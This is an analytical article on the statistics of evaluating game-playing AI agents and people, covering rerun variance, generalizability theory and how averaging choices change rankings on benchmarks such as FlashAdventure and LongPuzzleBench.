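Adventure games probably involve a lot of this kind of luck, because a player who overlooks one object can wander around for hundreds of steps. In Computer Office Escape, A needed 1,625 steps, while B and C needed fewer than 750 each. A may be bad at the pattern puzzles that fill this game, or may have noticed the orange blind, whose pattern unlocks a box, very late, and the step counts fit both explanations.

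Repeating the measurement, the usual practice, does not work for a murder mystery because the player already knows who did it on the second attempt.

### Generalizability theory

Researchers in education faced the same problem when schools began to test pupils with practical tasks instead of multiple-choice questions. Their main tool was generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book. It treats a score as a sample from all the scores a person could have received with other tasks, on other days or from other raters. The analyst divides the variation in scores into variance components, which measure how much comes from differences between people, differences between tasks, and interactions between these and other factors.

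If everyone does the same n tasks once, the reliability of a person's average is

reliability = V(person) / (V(person) + V(person × task and luck) / n),

where V stands for a variance component. A reliability near 1 means that a new set of similar tasks would put people in nearly the same order. The difficulty of the tasks does not appear in the formula, because a hard task lowers everyone's score and leaves the order unchanged. One can work out the reliability of n tasks from that of a single task with the same formula as for averages over several benchmarks.

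Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, applied the theory to five data sets. In one school task, pupils tested which of three paper towels absorbed the most water. In others, they classified leaves or worked out why the fish in a lake were dying. The military data came from machinists in a ship's engine room and from riflemen, whose tasks included setting up a helicopter landing zone.

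| Data | People | Variation from person × task | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science assessment | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The choice of tasks mattered far more than the choice of rater, which had little effect. In every set of data, the largest source of error was that people did well on some tasks and badly on others. This suggests that the uneven results of Ahn and colleagues' three players are normal and would persist with more players.

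However, in one of the school tasks, pupils used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside each of six sealed boxes. Although the boxes posed very similar problems, Shavelson and colleagues found that the largest source of error was again variation in which boxes each pupil did well on. Uneven results are therefore weak evidence that tasks differ in structure.

The researchers also had 26 pupils do two science tasks in May and again in October, to separate a lasting fit between pupil and task from changes between the two dates. The lasting fit accounted for 32% of the variation. Another 59% came from pupils doing better on one task in May and on the other in October. Stable differences between pupils accounted for only 4%, partly because most of these pupils scored near the top. With only one round of testing, the researchers could not have separated the 32% from the 59%, and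 nearly all the variation would have seemed to come from the tasks.

Cronbach and three co-authors raised this objection in 1997. Shavelson's team reanalysed its data for *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* and largely agreed, finding that the large variation between tasks had come from both sources. Sorting games into genres, like any grouping of similar tasks, can therefore reduce the error that comes from differences between tasks, but not the error that comes from people performing better on one day than on another.

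### What three players can establish

The estimated variance component for general skill among the three FlashAdventure players is slightly negative in both genres. Variance can't be negative, so researchers usually set such estimates to zero. By this estimate, even an average over ten games would give no information about which player is better.

But the estimate is extremely uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for the reliability of a single game runs from 0 to about 0.7 for the mysteries and from 0 to about 0.6 for the room escapes. These intervals include all five single-task reliabilities that Shavelson and colleagues found, and much higher ones. Skill may generally carry over quite well from one room escape to the next, and these three players may just happen to be about equally good, so that none of them had much of an advantage to carry over.

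Evaluations of AI models have the same problem when they include only a few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the variation came from models doing relatively well on one safety benchmark and relatively badly on another. The paper concludes that the data don't support using a single safety index for deployment decisions, though they don't prove such an index useless.

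Adding players would help more than adding games. If a single room-escape game were as reliable as a task in the California assessment, ten games would already give a reliability of 0.82, so thirty people playing the same ten would probably show whether some players are consistently faster than others. To separate the player-by-game interaction from luck, researchers would also need a second version of each game, with the same kinds of puzzles but different codes and hiding places. A player who was slow in both versions of Computer Office Escape probably has trouble with that kind of game.

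### Running an agent again

A human player can provide only one first attempt at a game, but an agent that keeps no memory between runs can provide as many as researchers want. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses this to describe an evaluation as two rounds of sampling, in which the researcher draws a task and then one or more attempts at it.

The ten reruns of GameWorld covered two Qwen models, each with two kinds of control. The table compares the overall progress scores on the benchmark's leaderboard with the averages and standard deviations over the reruns.

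| Model | Control | Leaderboard | Ten reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Mouse and keyboard | 30.8% | 30.9% ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Mouse and keyboard | 31.4% | 30.4% ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Named actions | 30.6% | 30.7% ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Named actions | 30.8% | 30.1% ± 0.5 |

The totals are stable, but not stable enough to rank such similar agents. The larger model is slightly ahead on the leaderboard with both kinds of control, but the smaller one is slightly ahead in the reruns. Ouyang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences without reruns.

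Scores on single games can vary more between runs than the total score does. Most of GameWorld's games gave similar results each time, but a few, including Hextris, Cubefield, Wordle and World's Hardest Game 2, varied much more. Random variation mostly cancels out in a total over 170 tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, shows how much instability a total can hide. The scores from five runs with the same model had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale, but results on 16 of the 32 test cases changed from run to run. The agent passed 15 of the others every time and failed one every time.

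GUI agents vary in the same way on ordinary software. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on OSWorld. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. On the 42% or so that it solved in some runs but not others, a single run could have shown either success or failure. Results vary less when the tasks are easy for the agent. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran several small models twice on 278 tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini passed about 85% of them with browser tools. Of the tasks it solved at least once, it solved 90% in both runs.

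Luck can also reverse the order of two agents on one task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 in its first two runs and 0.70 in its third. Depending on the run, either model could therefore appear much better suited to expense claims. The paper attributes this variation to the way early steps in a long task determine what is possible later, as they also do in adventure games.

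### Separating fit from luck in FlashAdventure

FlashAdventure's main results come from single runs, but the three-run experiment on one game per genre included four agents. These are their average progress scores, with standard deviations:

| Game | GPT-4o in Cradle | Claude in Cradle | Claude computer use | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock Holmes 2 | 4.2 ± 7.2 | 16.7 ± 7.2 | 37.5 ± 0.0 | 54.2 ± 7.2 |
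| Grim Tales: The Bride | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 75.0 ± 8.3 | 83.3 ± 8.3 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Camping Room Escape | 3.7 ± 6.4 | 7.4 ± 12.8 | 25.9 ± 6.4 | 40.7 ± 6.4 |
| Idol Days Sim Date | 17.1 ± 4.8 | 10.1 ± 2.7 | 79.1 ± 35.8 | 45.3 ± 36.3 |
| Sort the Court | 55.9 ± 8.0 | 53.9 ± 0.4 | 83.4 ± 7.1 | 101.2 ± 6.2 |

(In visual novels and simulations, the score can exceed 100% because it is relative to what a human player achieved.)

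Because the agents played each game more than once, the variance components can be estimated separately. Of the variation left after subtracting each game's average, about 56% comes from stable differences between the agents, 26% from the agent-by-game interaction and 17% from luck. With only one run per game, the last two could not have been separated, and about 40% of the apparent interaction would have been luck. The rest seems to reflect real differences in the agents' strengths across games.

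About half of the interaction comes from Grim Tales, where GPT-4o found none of the hidden objects and the other agents found most or all of them. Ahn and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o failed because of UGround, the component that locates things on the screen for it. More than three quarters of the luck comes from two agents in Idol Days. The step counts suggest that the three runs include the one from the main experiment. If so, Claude without COAST must have scored about 49%, 70% and 119%, and COAST about 23%, 26% and 87%. Claude without COAST would then score higher in seven of the nine possible pairings of their runs.

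The reliability formula can also show how many runs a comparison needs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) takes n as the number of runs instead of the number of tasks and solves for the n that gives a reliability of 0.8. This gives four runs for each of the four agents in Idol Days. The figure is rough, because three runs per agent are hardly enough to estimate how much the scores vary.

This analysis supports Ahn and colleagues' first claim more than their second. Each of the five games comes from a different genre, so the interaction mixes differences between genres with differences between individual games. Their evidence for variation within a genre is still the table of human step counts, in which we can't separate luck from interaction.

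### More runs or more games

Reruns use up money that could pay for more tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculate the trade-off for an agent's average score. If the agent attempts n tasks T times each, the variance of its average is

V(between tasks) / n + V(within tasks) / (n × T).

If the total number of attempts, n × T, is fixed, only the first term can change, and it shrinks as n grows. The most precise average therefore comes from attempting as many different tasks as possible once each. But with one attempt per task, interaction cannot be separated from luck, so a researcher who wants to know whether games in a genre differ needs at least two runs per game.

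Some tasks need many more attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 attempt questions from GAIA, a benchmark for agents that search and use tools, 64 times each. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time. Only 30% of the variation in its results came from some questions being harder for it than others, and the other 70% was luck. GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time on the same questions, and 63% of the variation in its results came from differences between the questions.

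Language models choose their words partly at random, but researchers can make them always pick the most likely word. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this with three smaller agents on OSWorld. Two became more consistent, and one became less consistent. All three still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another, so random word choice explains only part of the variation between runs.

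The largest study of this kind, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), applied generalizability theory to 22 agent benchmarks and has the same gap as the human step counts. Hardy, Azam and colleagues could not separate the three-way interaction between model, harness and task from luck because, they note, researchers rarely run the same model in the same harness on the same task twice.

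When the aim was to rank models regardless of their harness, the estimated gain in reliability from adding similar tasks was less than 0.1 for every benchmark, even with an unlimited number of tasks. For Online-Mind2Web, a web benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. The main obstacle was that a model's rank depended on its harness, and adding tasks does not average that out. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks, however, raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

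The same reasoning applies to genres. If agents have strengths specific to room escapes, a sixteenth room escape will reflect those same strengths, while a game from another genre will help average them out. If their strengths are specific to single games, a new room escape is nearly as informative as any other new game. To find out which is true, researchers would have to run several agents repeatedly on several games from each genre. GameWorld's reruns come close, with ten runs of every game, but they include only two models, which are from the same family and have nearly equal scores.

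## What a single average conceals

COAST, the best agent in FlashAdventure, has a success rate of 5.9% and an average progress score of 19.9%. Both figures are averages over 34 very different games. *FlashAdventure* also lists every agent's result in every game, so readers can check how well the averages describe those results. The table shows average progress by genre for the three strongest agents and for people who stopped at the same 1,000-step limit. "Claude" here means the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without COAST.

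| Genre | Games | OpenAI's agent | Claude | COAST | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery/detective | 11 | 11.6% | 6.7% | 13.9% | 93.3% |
| Hidden object | 2 | 100% | 83.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Room escape | 15 | 8.0% | 10.6% | 12.4% | 72.6% |
| Visual novel | 4 | 8.9% | 23.6% | 9.8% | 63.7% |
| Simulation | 2 | 20.3% | 43.7% | 49.7% | 57.8% |
| **Task average** | 34 | 15.4% | 17.1% | 19.9% | 79.0% |

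These agents all date from 2025. The *FlashAdventure* project page lists only the original agents, and nobody appears to have published newer runs. Agents have improved a lot since then. In December 2026, for example, an open agent called Lumine 2 finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077 with only the screen as input, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The FlashAdventure scores are useful for studying averages, but they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

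### How COAST works

COAST repeats a cycle of three stages until it runs out of steps. First, a "seeker" explores for 15 steps and records clues, where it found them, and what they might be used for. Next, a "mapper" compares these clues with what the agent saw earlier and proposes up to five subtasks, such as using a newspaper to replace the dirty one in a bird cage. Finally, a "solver" spends up to five steps on each subtask. In visual novels and simulations, the seeker gets five steps and the solver two.

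To find out which stages matter, Ahn and colleagues tested COAST with some stages removed on one game from each genre. Average progress was 42.4% with the seeker alone, 57.9% with the seeker and solver, and 65.6% with all three stages. Claude without COAST reached 59.8%, so the seeker and solver did not help on average without the mapper. Most of the mapper's benefit came from Sherlock Holmes 2 and Camping Room Escape, where progress rose by 25 and 11 percentage points. Both games require the player to use clues long after finding them, which fits the explanation that the mapper helps connect clues to their uses. However, each result is from a single run.

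The 65.6% is more than three times COAST's average over the whole benchmark. In every genre, the game chosen for this test was the one in which COAST made the most progress, or tied for the most. Choosing such games makes sense, because removing a component can't lower a score that is already zero. But the sample is unusually favourable to COAST, whose lead over Claude is 5.8 points on these five games, compared with 2.8 points on all 34.

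Ahn and colleagues used the same five games to test whether COAST's advantage came merely from better instructions. They combined the instructions for its three stages into one prompt and gave it to Claude. Claude's average score fell from 59.8% to 46.6%, which they take as evidence that the structure matters more than the wording. Almost four fifths of that drop comes from Idol Days Sim Date, where Claude's score varied by tens of points between identical runs. Sherlock Holmes 2 and Camping Room Escape provide better evidence for their conclusion, because in each game Claude made exactly as much progress with the combined prompt as without it, while COAST made more.

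### Two finished games and seventeen zeros

COAST's 5.9% success rate comes entirely from the two hidden object games, each scored on a single scene, so it does not mean that COAST had a small chance of finishing any given game. COAST finished one of these two games again in all three reruns, so it was very reliable at one short task. Apart from its later successes in Sort the Court, it did not complete a full story.

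Progress scores are just as uneven across games. COAST made no measurable progress in 17 games, and its median score is 0.45%. The two hidden object games contribute 5.9 of the 19.9 percentage points in its average and Sort the Court adds 2.8, so these three games account for 44% of the average. Without the hidden object games, the average would be 14.9%.

All eight agents in the paper scored zero on the same 17 games (seven mysteries and ten room escapes). These games make up half of the benchmark, and they lower every average without showing any differences between these agents. They still show how far agents have to go, and they may separate stronger agents in the future.

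An agent that scores zero may still have achieved something. The five room escapes in which COAST made progress have 9.4 milestones on average, while the other ten have 5.2. No agent made progress in a room escape with fewer than seven milestones. In all five games with progress, most milestones are items to collect, some of which may be easy to find. In Machine Room Escape, the first milestone is copying the pattern for a door, so an agent could explore the room and find useful clues without scoring anything. Some of the difference in scores between these games may therefore come from how finely Ahn and colleagues divided them into milestones.

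Low scores can also have different causes. In one experiment, Ahn and colleagues gave Claude hints from a walkthrough whenever it had made no progress for a while. In Sherlock Holmes: The Tea Shop Murder Mystery, Claude reached only one of six milestones without hints but completed the game in 758 steps with them. In Computer Office Escape, it failed to reach even the first milestone with hints. Claude could carry out a plan for the murder mystery once it had one, but in the escape room it could not match the patterns it was told to use. Better planning would help with the first problem but probably not the second, and an average score does not distinguish between them.

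### When the same score means different things

COAST averaged 49.7% across the two simulations, but it scored 95.5% in Sort the Court and only 3.9% in Community College Sim, where the player has 100 days to study, socialise and survive college.

The two scores are also on different scales. In Sort the Court, the score combines the kingdom's population and happiness, each as a share of the highest value from human walkthroughs. Even weak agents can do fairly well by answering yes or no. GPT-4o in Cradle scored 64.6% on this game, although it averaged 4.6% across the benchmark. In Community College Sim, the score is the sum of the character's intelligence and social skills, and people reached 27.4% within 1,000 steps. COAST outscored people in Sort the Court but got about a seventh as far as they did in Community College Sim.

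The same milestone score can also reflect different performance relative to humans. COAST reached 44.4% of the milestones in both Camping Room Escape and Vending Machine Room. That equals the human average after 1,000 steps in Camping Room Escape, but in Vending Machine Room all the human players escaped before the step limit.

One can correct for these differences by dividing each agent's score in a game by the human score under the same step limit. The averages then become 18.3% for OpenAI's agent, 21.0% for Claude and 23.9% for COAST, so the order doesn't change. However, each human score comes from only three people, so a single slow player can make an agent look much better.

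### Where COAST's lead comes from

An average over all games is the sum of the genre averages, each multiplied by the genre's weight:

overall score = w₁ × m₁ + w₂ × m₂ + … + w₅ × m₅,

where m is the average score in a genre, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weights are the genres' shares of the games in a task average and one fifth each in a genre average. The difference between two agents can be divided up in the same way. The next table does this for COAST's lead over Claude, in percentage points.

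| Genre | COAST minus Claude | Contribution to task average | Contribution to genre average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery/detective | +7.1 | +2.30 | +1.42 |
| Hidden object | +16.7 | +0.98 | +3.33 |
| Room escape | +1.7 | +0.77 | +0.35 |
| Visual novel | −13.8 | −1.63 | −2.77 |
| Simulation | +6.1 | +0.36 | +1.21 |
| **Total** | | **+2.78** | **+3.55** |

COAST leads in four genres but loses badly in visual novels. Its overall lead of 2.8 points would be 4.4 if the two agents had tied there.

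COAST's gains depend on very few events. Its advantage in mysteries comes from five extra milestones in three games, out of 65 in the genre. In room escapes, it reached three more milestones than Claude in two games and one fewer in another. In the hidden object games, it found the four objects that Claude missed.

COAST's loss in visual novels comes mainly from Idol Days, where Claude scored 69.8% and COAST 25.6%. In the other three visual novels, Claude led by an average of only 3.7 points. Because scores in Idol Days vary so much between runs, three-run averages are a useful check, though they exist for only five of the games. Using them reduces the loss in visual novels from 13.8 points to 11.2 and hardly changes the overall lead, which is then 2.9 points.

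It is uncertain whether COAST would keep its lead on other games. If the 34 games were a random sample of similar adventure games, a 95% confidence interval for the lead would run from about −2 to +7.5 points. The interval is wide because the two agents tied in 20 games and differed by up to 44 points in the other 14. COAST's clue memory probably helps in some mysteries and room escapes, as the reruns also suggest, but the average alone would not show this.

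### The agent that finishes more games has a lower average

OpenAI's agent completed two games and Claude completed none, yet Claude has the higher average progress, 17.1% against 15.4%. The average includes partial progress, which a count of completed games leaves out.

Claude's success rate of zero understates how well it did. It found 11 of the 12 objects in one hidden object game and nine in the other. If it had found the remaining four, its success rate would have matched that of OpenAI's agent, but its average progress would have risen by only one point. Finding 11 objects counts the same as finding none in a success rate, which makes sense if a nearly finished task has no value to the user.

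Claude's higher average progress comes from two games. It beat OpenAI's agent by 52 points in Idol Days and by 41 in Sort the Court. On the other 32 games, OpenAI's agent was ahead by an average of 1.1 points. Claude did better in room escapes, visual novels and simulations, but OpenAI's agent did better in mysteries and hidden object games, so the average would mislead someone choosing between them for a detective game.

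Model rankings often reverse between categories outside games too. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of language model pairs ranked in one order on science questions and the opposite order on art and sports questions. Many pairs with similar overall accuracy also had clearly different strengths.

### Choosing the weights

With equal weight for every genre, average progress nearly doubles:

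| | OpenAI's agent | Claude | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task average | 15.4% | 17.1% | 19.9% |
| Genre average | 29.7% | 33.6% | 37.1% |

The genre average is higher because it raises the weight of the two hidden object games from 6% to 20%, not because the agents improved. These games now provide 20 of COAST's 37 points. Each counts for 10% of the total, while each room escape counts for 1.3%. The agents rank in the same order as before, but for a different reason, since 3.3 points of COAST's 3.5-point lead now come from the four objects that Claude missed. That is a weak reason to prefer one agent over another for adventure games, because the four objects are from only two pictures.

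Equal weights are still common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) averages scores within categories such as safety and instruction-following, and then across categories. This keeps a category from dominating just because it has many tests, but it gives each test in a small category a lot of influence. The average also depends on which items count as separate tasks. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) treats every combination of a game and a difficulty as one objective, so a game with more difficulty settings gets more weight in an average over objectives.

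Claude can overtake COAST if visual novels get enough weight. Let w be their weight, with the other genres sharing the rest in proportion to their number of games. COAST leads by 5.0 points on average in the other 30 games and trails by 13.8 in the visual novels, so its lead is

(1 − w) × 5.0 − w × 13.8.

COAST's lead over Claude reaches zero when w, the weight of visual novels, is about 27%. Visual novels have a weight of 12% in the task average and 20% in the genre average, so COAST wins under both. With the three-run averages for the five games that have them, the crossover is at about 30%. If the other four genres have equal weights instead, it is at about 36%. A higher weight would be reasonable for somebody who wants an agent mainly for dating games, and on this evidence Claude would be the better choice for them.

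Benchmark designers can test how much a ranking depends on category weights by varying them. *HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how scenes with hands will change, normally weights six categories equally. As a check, it varied each weight between 0.5 and 1.5 times its normal value. The leader stayed the same, but some models in the middle changed places, and a few moved by up to three positions.

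If the same test on FlashAdventure lets each genre's weight vary between 10% and 30%, COAST stays ahead of Claude under almost all weightings. Their scores are nearly equal only under the weighting least favourable to COAST, which gives 30% each to visual novels and room escapes, 20% to simulations and 10% to each of the other two genres. Claude can lose second place to OpenAI's agent, which leads it by about two points when mysteries and hidden object games get 30% each, room escapes 20% and the other two genres 10% each. OpenAI's agent cannot overtake COAST under any weighting, because COAST did at least as well in every genre.

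*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) looks at rankings from another angle and asks how many tests a developer would have to train for in order to reach first place. For a plain average over m tests, the answer is the smallest number of tests for which

sum of the largest possible gains ≥ m × gap to the leader.

Claude's average over 34 games is 2.78 points below COAST's, a total gap of about 95 points. Claude could gain up to 100 points on a game in which it scored zero, so learning to finish one such room escape would put it in first place. Under the genre average, it would need to finish three such room escapes or two mysteries, but only one visual novel. The weights therefore also affect which games a developer has most reason to work on.

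### Averages that penalise low scores

A benchmark designer who wants an agent's weaknesses to count more can use a harmonic mean, which is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for handling long texts, combines three category scores this way. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54, compared with an ordinary average of 70. The choice made little difference to how *ATLAS* ranked 26 models, since the rankings from the two means had a correlation of at least 0.995.

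The choice matters more when scores are close to zero. SWE-fficiency, a test with 498 tasks in which coding agents make software run faster, also uses a harmonic mean. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in several agents' scores. The paper accepts that benchmark designers may want to penalize bad slowdowns, but notes that a difference in rank may then reflect little more than a few failures.

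In FlashAdventure, a harmonic mean over games could not rank the eight agents, because each has a zero on at least one game and would therefore score zero overall. The top three agents have no zeros among their five genre averages, and the harmonic mean of those averages is 13.0% for OpenAI's agent, 15.6% for Claude and 17.5% for COAST. The order is the same as before, but COAST's lead is smaller because the harmonic mean gives more weight to low scores, such as its results in visual novels.

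### What Atari researchers learned about averages

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have long had to summarise scores from dozens of Atari games. Points in one game aren't comparable with points in another, so they usually convert them to a common scale:

normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

On a human-normalized scale, random play scores 0 and an average person scores 1. But an agent can score far above 1, and a few games with such scores can dominate the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that two algorithms scored above 50 on the game James Bond. In a benchmark of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds more than 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as playing every game at human level.

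Many researchers therefore switched to the median, which a single extreme score barely affects. But an agent can score zero on almost half of the games without lowering its median. In FlashAdventure, the median is useless for a different reason, which is that a tiny score in one game can decide which agent ranks higher. The median there lies halfway between the 17th and 18th lowest scores, and for COAST these are zero and the 0.9% it scored in Pico Sim Date. OpenAI's agent has a median of 0.05%, above Claude's zero, because it won 0.1% of the possible affection in one dating game.

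Medians also require many runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drew smaller sets of runs to see how much the results varied. Researchers typically used three to ten runs per game, but a reliable comparison of medians needed about 50 to 100. Several published medians were well above or below the algorithm's expected median.

Some researchers prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and varies less between sets of runs than the median. For the 34 FlashAdventure games, it drops eight scores from each end and gives 6.4% for OpenAI's agent, 6.5% for Claude and 7.6% for COAST. Half or more of the remaining scores are zeros. It also drops COAST's best eight results, including both games it finished. If COAST had found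 only half of the hidden objects, its interquartile mean would be the same.

Discarding the highest scores is a sensible way to deal with Atari scores of 50 times human level. But milestone scores in FlashAdventure can't exceed 100%, and the few high ones are often the most interesting results. Discarding them hides the only games that an agent came close to finishing.

Average rank avoids the problem of different scales by ranking the agents from best to worst in each game and then averaging each agent's ranks. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses average ranks because its tasks have measures that cannot sensibly be added. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) gives tied models the midpoint of the ranks they share. With this rule, the average ranks are 1.87 for COAST, 2.03 for Claude and 2.10 for OpenAI's agent.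 They are close partly because all three agents tied in 19 games.

Ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. OpenAI's agent led COAST by only 0.7 points in Kingdom Days (2.2% to 1.5%), but that lead counts as much as Claude's 44-point lead over COAST in Idol Days. Models with nearly the same average rank can also have very different strengths, as three models in GameVerse did.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the chance that one agent beats another on a randomly chosen task. COAST did better than Claude in nine games, did worse in five, and tied in 20. Counting each tie as half a win, COAST's chance of beating Claude is 56%. This measure is easy to understand, but like average rank, it treats a one-point win the same as a fifty-point win.

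A performance profile avoids choosing one number. It shows the share of results above each possible score. Researchers first used such profiles to compare optimisation software, and the creators of the Atari benchmark proposed a similar curve as a more general version of the median. Here is a simple version for FlashAdventure, with the number of games in which each agent reached a given level of progress:

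| Progress | OpenAI's agent | Claude | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0% | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| At least 25% | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| At least 50% | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| At least 75% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The table shows many zeros and few finished games. OpenAI's agent and Claude change places depending on the measure because Claude got at least a quarter of the way through more games, while OpenAI's agent finished more of them.

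Profiles of Atari algorithms also cross. Agarwal and colleagues found that IQN seemed better than Rainbow at reaching twice the human score or more, but worse at reaching lower scores. They also found that the ranking of algorithms on 55 Atari games depended on the measure. Recent algorithms had generally improved their average scores relative to people, even though they seemed to do worse on games in which they were still below human level.

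A profile does not show which games an agent is good at. COAST made at least 50% progress in two mysteries, two hidden object games and Sort the Court. Claude did so in the same hidden object games, Sort the Court and Idol Days. If COAST's mystery scores were swapped with its scores in two visual novels, its profile would be the same. A full table of games shows this information, but it is hard to read with more than a few tasks. For FlashAdventure, the five genre averages are a useful compromise, as long as the reader can also see the individual scores in genres like simulation, where the average is not close to either game's score.

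## Difficulty and rule structure within puzzle games

Games of the same genre can differ in difficulty and in how their rules treat mistakes. FlashAdventure reveals little about either difference because its agents made no progress in half of the games. Current agents do much better in *LongPuzzleBench*, which tested them in September 2026 on 114 levels of six browser puzzle games.

| Game | Levels per tier | What the player does | Can a legal move make the level unsolvable? |
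|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt Unscrew | 8 easy, 8 hard | Moves screws to free holes until every board comes off | Yes |
| Nut and Bolt | 3 easy, 3 medium, 3 hard, 3 extreme, 1 nightmare | Sorts coloured nuts until every bolt in use is full and holds one colour | Yes |
| Rush Hour | 10 easy, 10 medium, 10 hard | Slides vehicles aside until the target vehicle can leave | No |
| Truck Escape | 5 in a single tier | Sends vehicles off in an order that works | No |
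| Maze Paint | 10 easy, 10 medium, 10 hard | Slides through a maze and paints every cell | No |
| Color Connect | 10 easy, 10 hard | Joins matching pairs with paths that do not overlap | No |

A bad move in Rush Hour only makes the solution longer, because the player can slide the vehicle back. In Bolt Unscrew and in Nut and Bolt, a bad move can lose the level, and the game gives no warning.

The benchmark has 16 objectives, one for each tier of each game. The agent receives a sentence naming the game and the difficulty, and has 60 minutes to solve all the levels in that tier. It has to work out the rules by playing, cannot skip a level, and must notice for itself when it needs to restart one. In the main setting it sees screenshots and can only use the mouse and keyboard.

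### How a board becomes unsolvable

In Bolt Unscrew, a board comes off when no screws hold it, which can open up new holes. Moving a screw without releasing a board just takes up a free hole, and once every hole is filled, the player can't move any screws.

The first hard level has 24 boards. An agent's attempt and a known solution both began by removing four boards in three moves, which left two free holes. The next move in the solution released three more boards and opened another hole. The agent instead filled the two remaining holes and got stuck with 20 boards still in place. It followed the same path in 10 of 12 retries.

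When only one hole was left, 55 of the 73 moves that agents made in these retries filled it and ended the level. In 28 of those 55 cases, the agent had written that the move would release a board, so many of these moves were miscalculations. The one human player in the study made such mistakes too, hitting a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels, but eventually solved every level.

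Agents fail differently in Maze Paint, which has no dead ends. The player can reach the last cells only by sliding over painted ones, so most late moves bring no visible progress. In the last fifth of the board, 30% of moves in failed attempts led back to an exact earlier state, compared with 6% in successful ones. The failed attempts may have been on harder levels, so this doesn't prove that going in circles caused the failures.

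*LongPuzzleBench* attributes both kinds of failure to one weakness: agents judge a move by the progress they can see, not by the options it leaves. The Bolt Unscrew attempts fit this explanation well, but the evidence from Maze Paint is weaker. When the researchers replaced one wasteful move with an optimal one, the number of completed levels changed by only one in 27.

Puzzles outside this benchmark divide in the same way. *PACE* (2026) points out that pushes in Sokoban are irreversible, unlike mistakes in a sliding puzzle. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2026) compared Sokoban with a maze game that uses the same pictures but has no boxes. GPT-6.1 solved 81.3% of the Sokoban levels and 99.6% of the mazes when it played from images and saw the updated board at least every three moves. When GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played Sokoban with the same frequency of updates, from images or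 text, 131 of their 140 failures ended with a push that made the level unsolvable. The mazes were also shorter, needing at most 17 moves while some Sokoban solutions took 67, so irreversible moves may explain only part of the gap between the two games.

### Results by game and tier

Ten general-purpose agents attempted each objective once with mouse and keyboard alone. The table shows how many of them solved it.

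| Game | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Nightmare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt Unscrew | 9 | – | 0 | – | – |
| Nut and Bolt | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rush Hour | 9 | 7 | 3 | – | – |
| Truck Escape (single tier) | 10 | – | – | – | – |
| Maze Paint | 9 | 6 | 1 | – | – |
| Color Connect | 5 | – | 2 | – | – |

The success rate falls from 87% on the easiest tier of each game (52 of the 84 successes) to 67% on medium tiers (20) and 17% on harder tiers (12). GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol account for all 12 successes on the harder tiers. Four smaller models trained specifically to operate GUIs solved no objectives.

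Difficulty strongly affects agents' results even when the rules stay the same. In Maze Paint, the shortest solution to a level averages 8.8 slides on the easy tier, 14.0 on medium and 21.7 on hard. Nine agents finished the easy tier, six finished medium and one finished hard.

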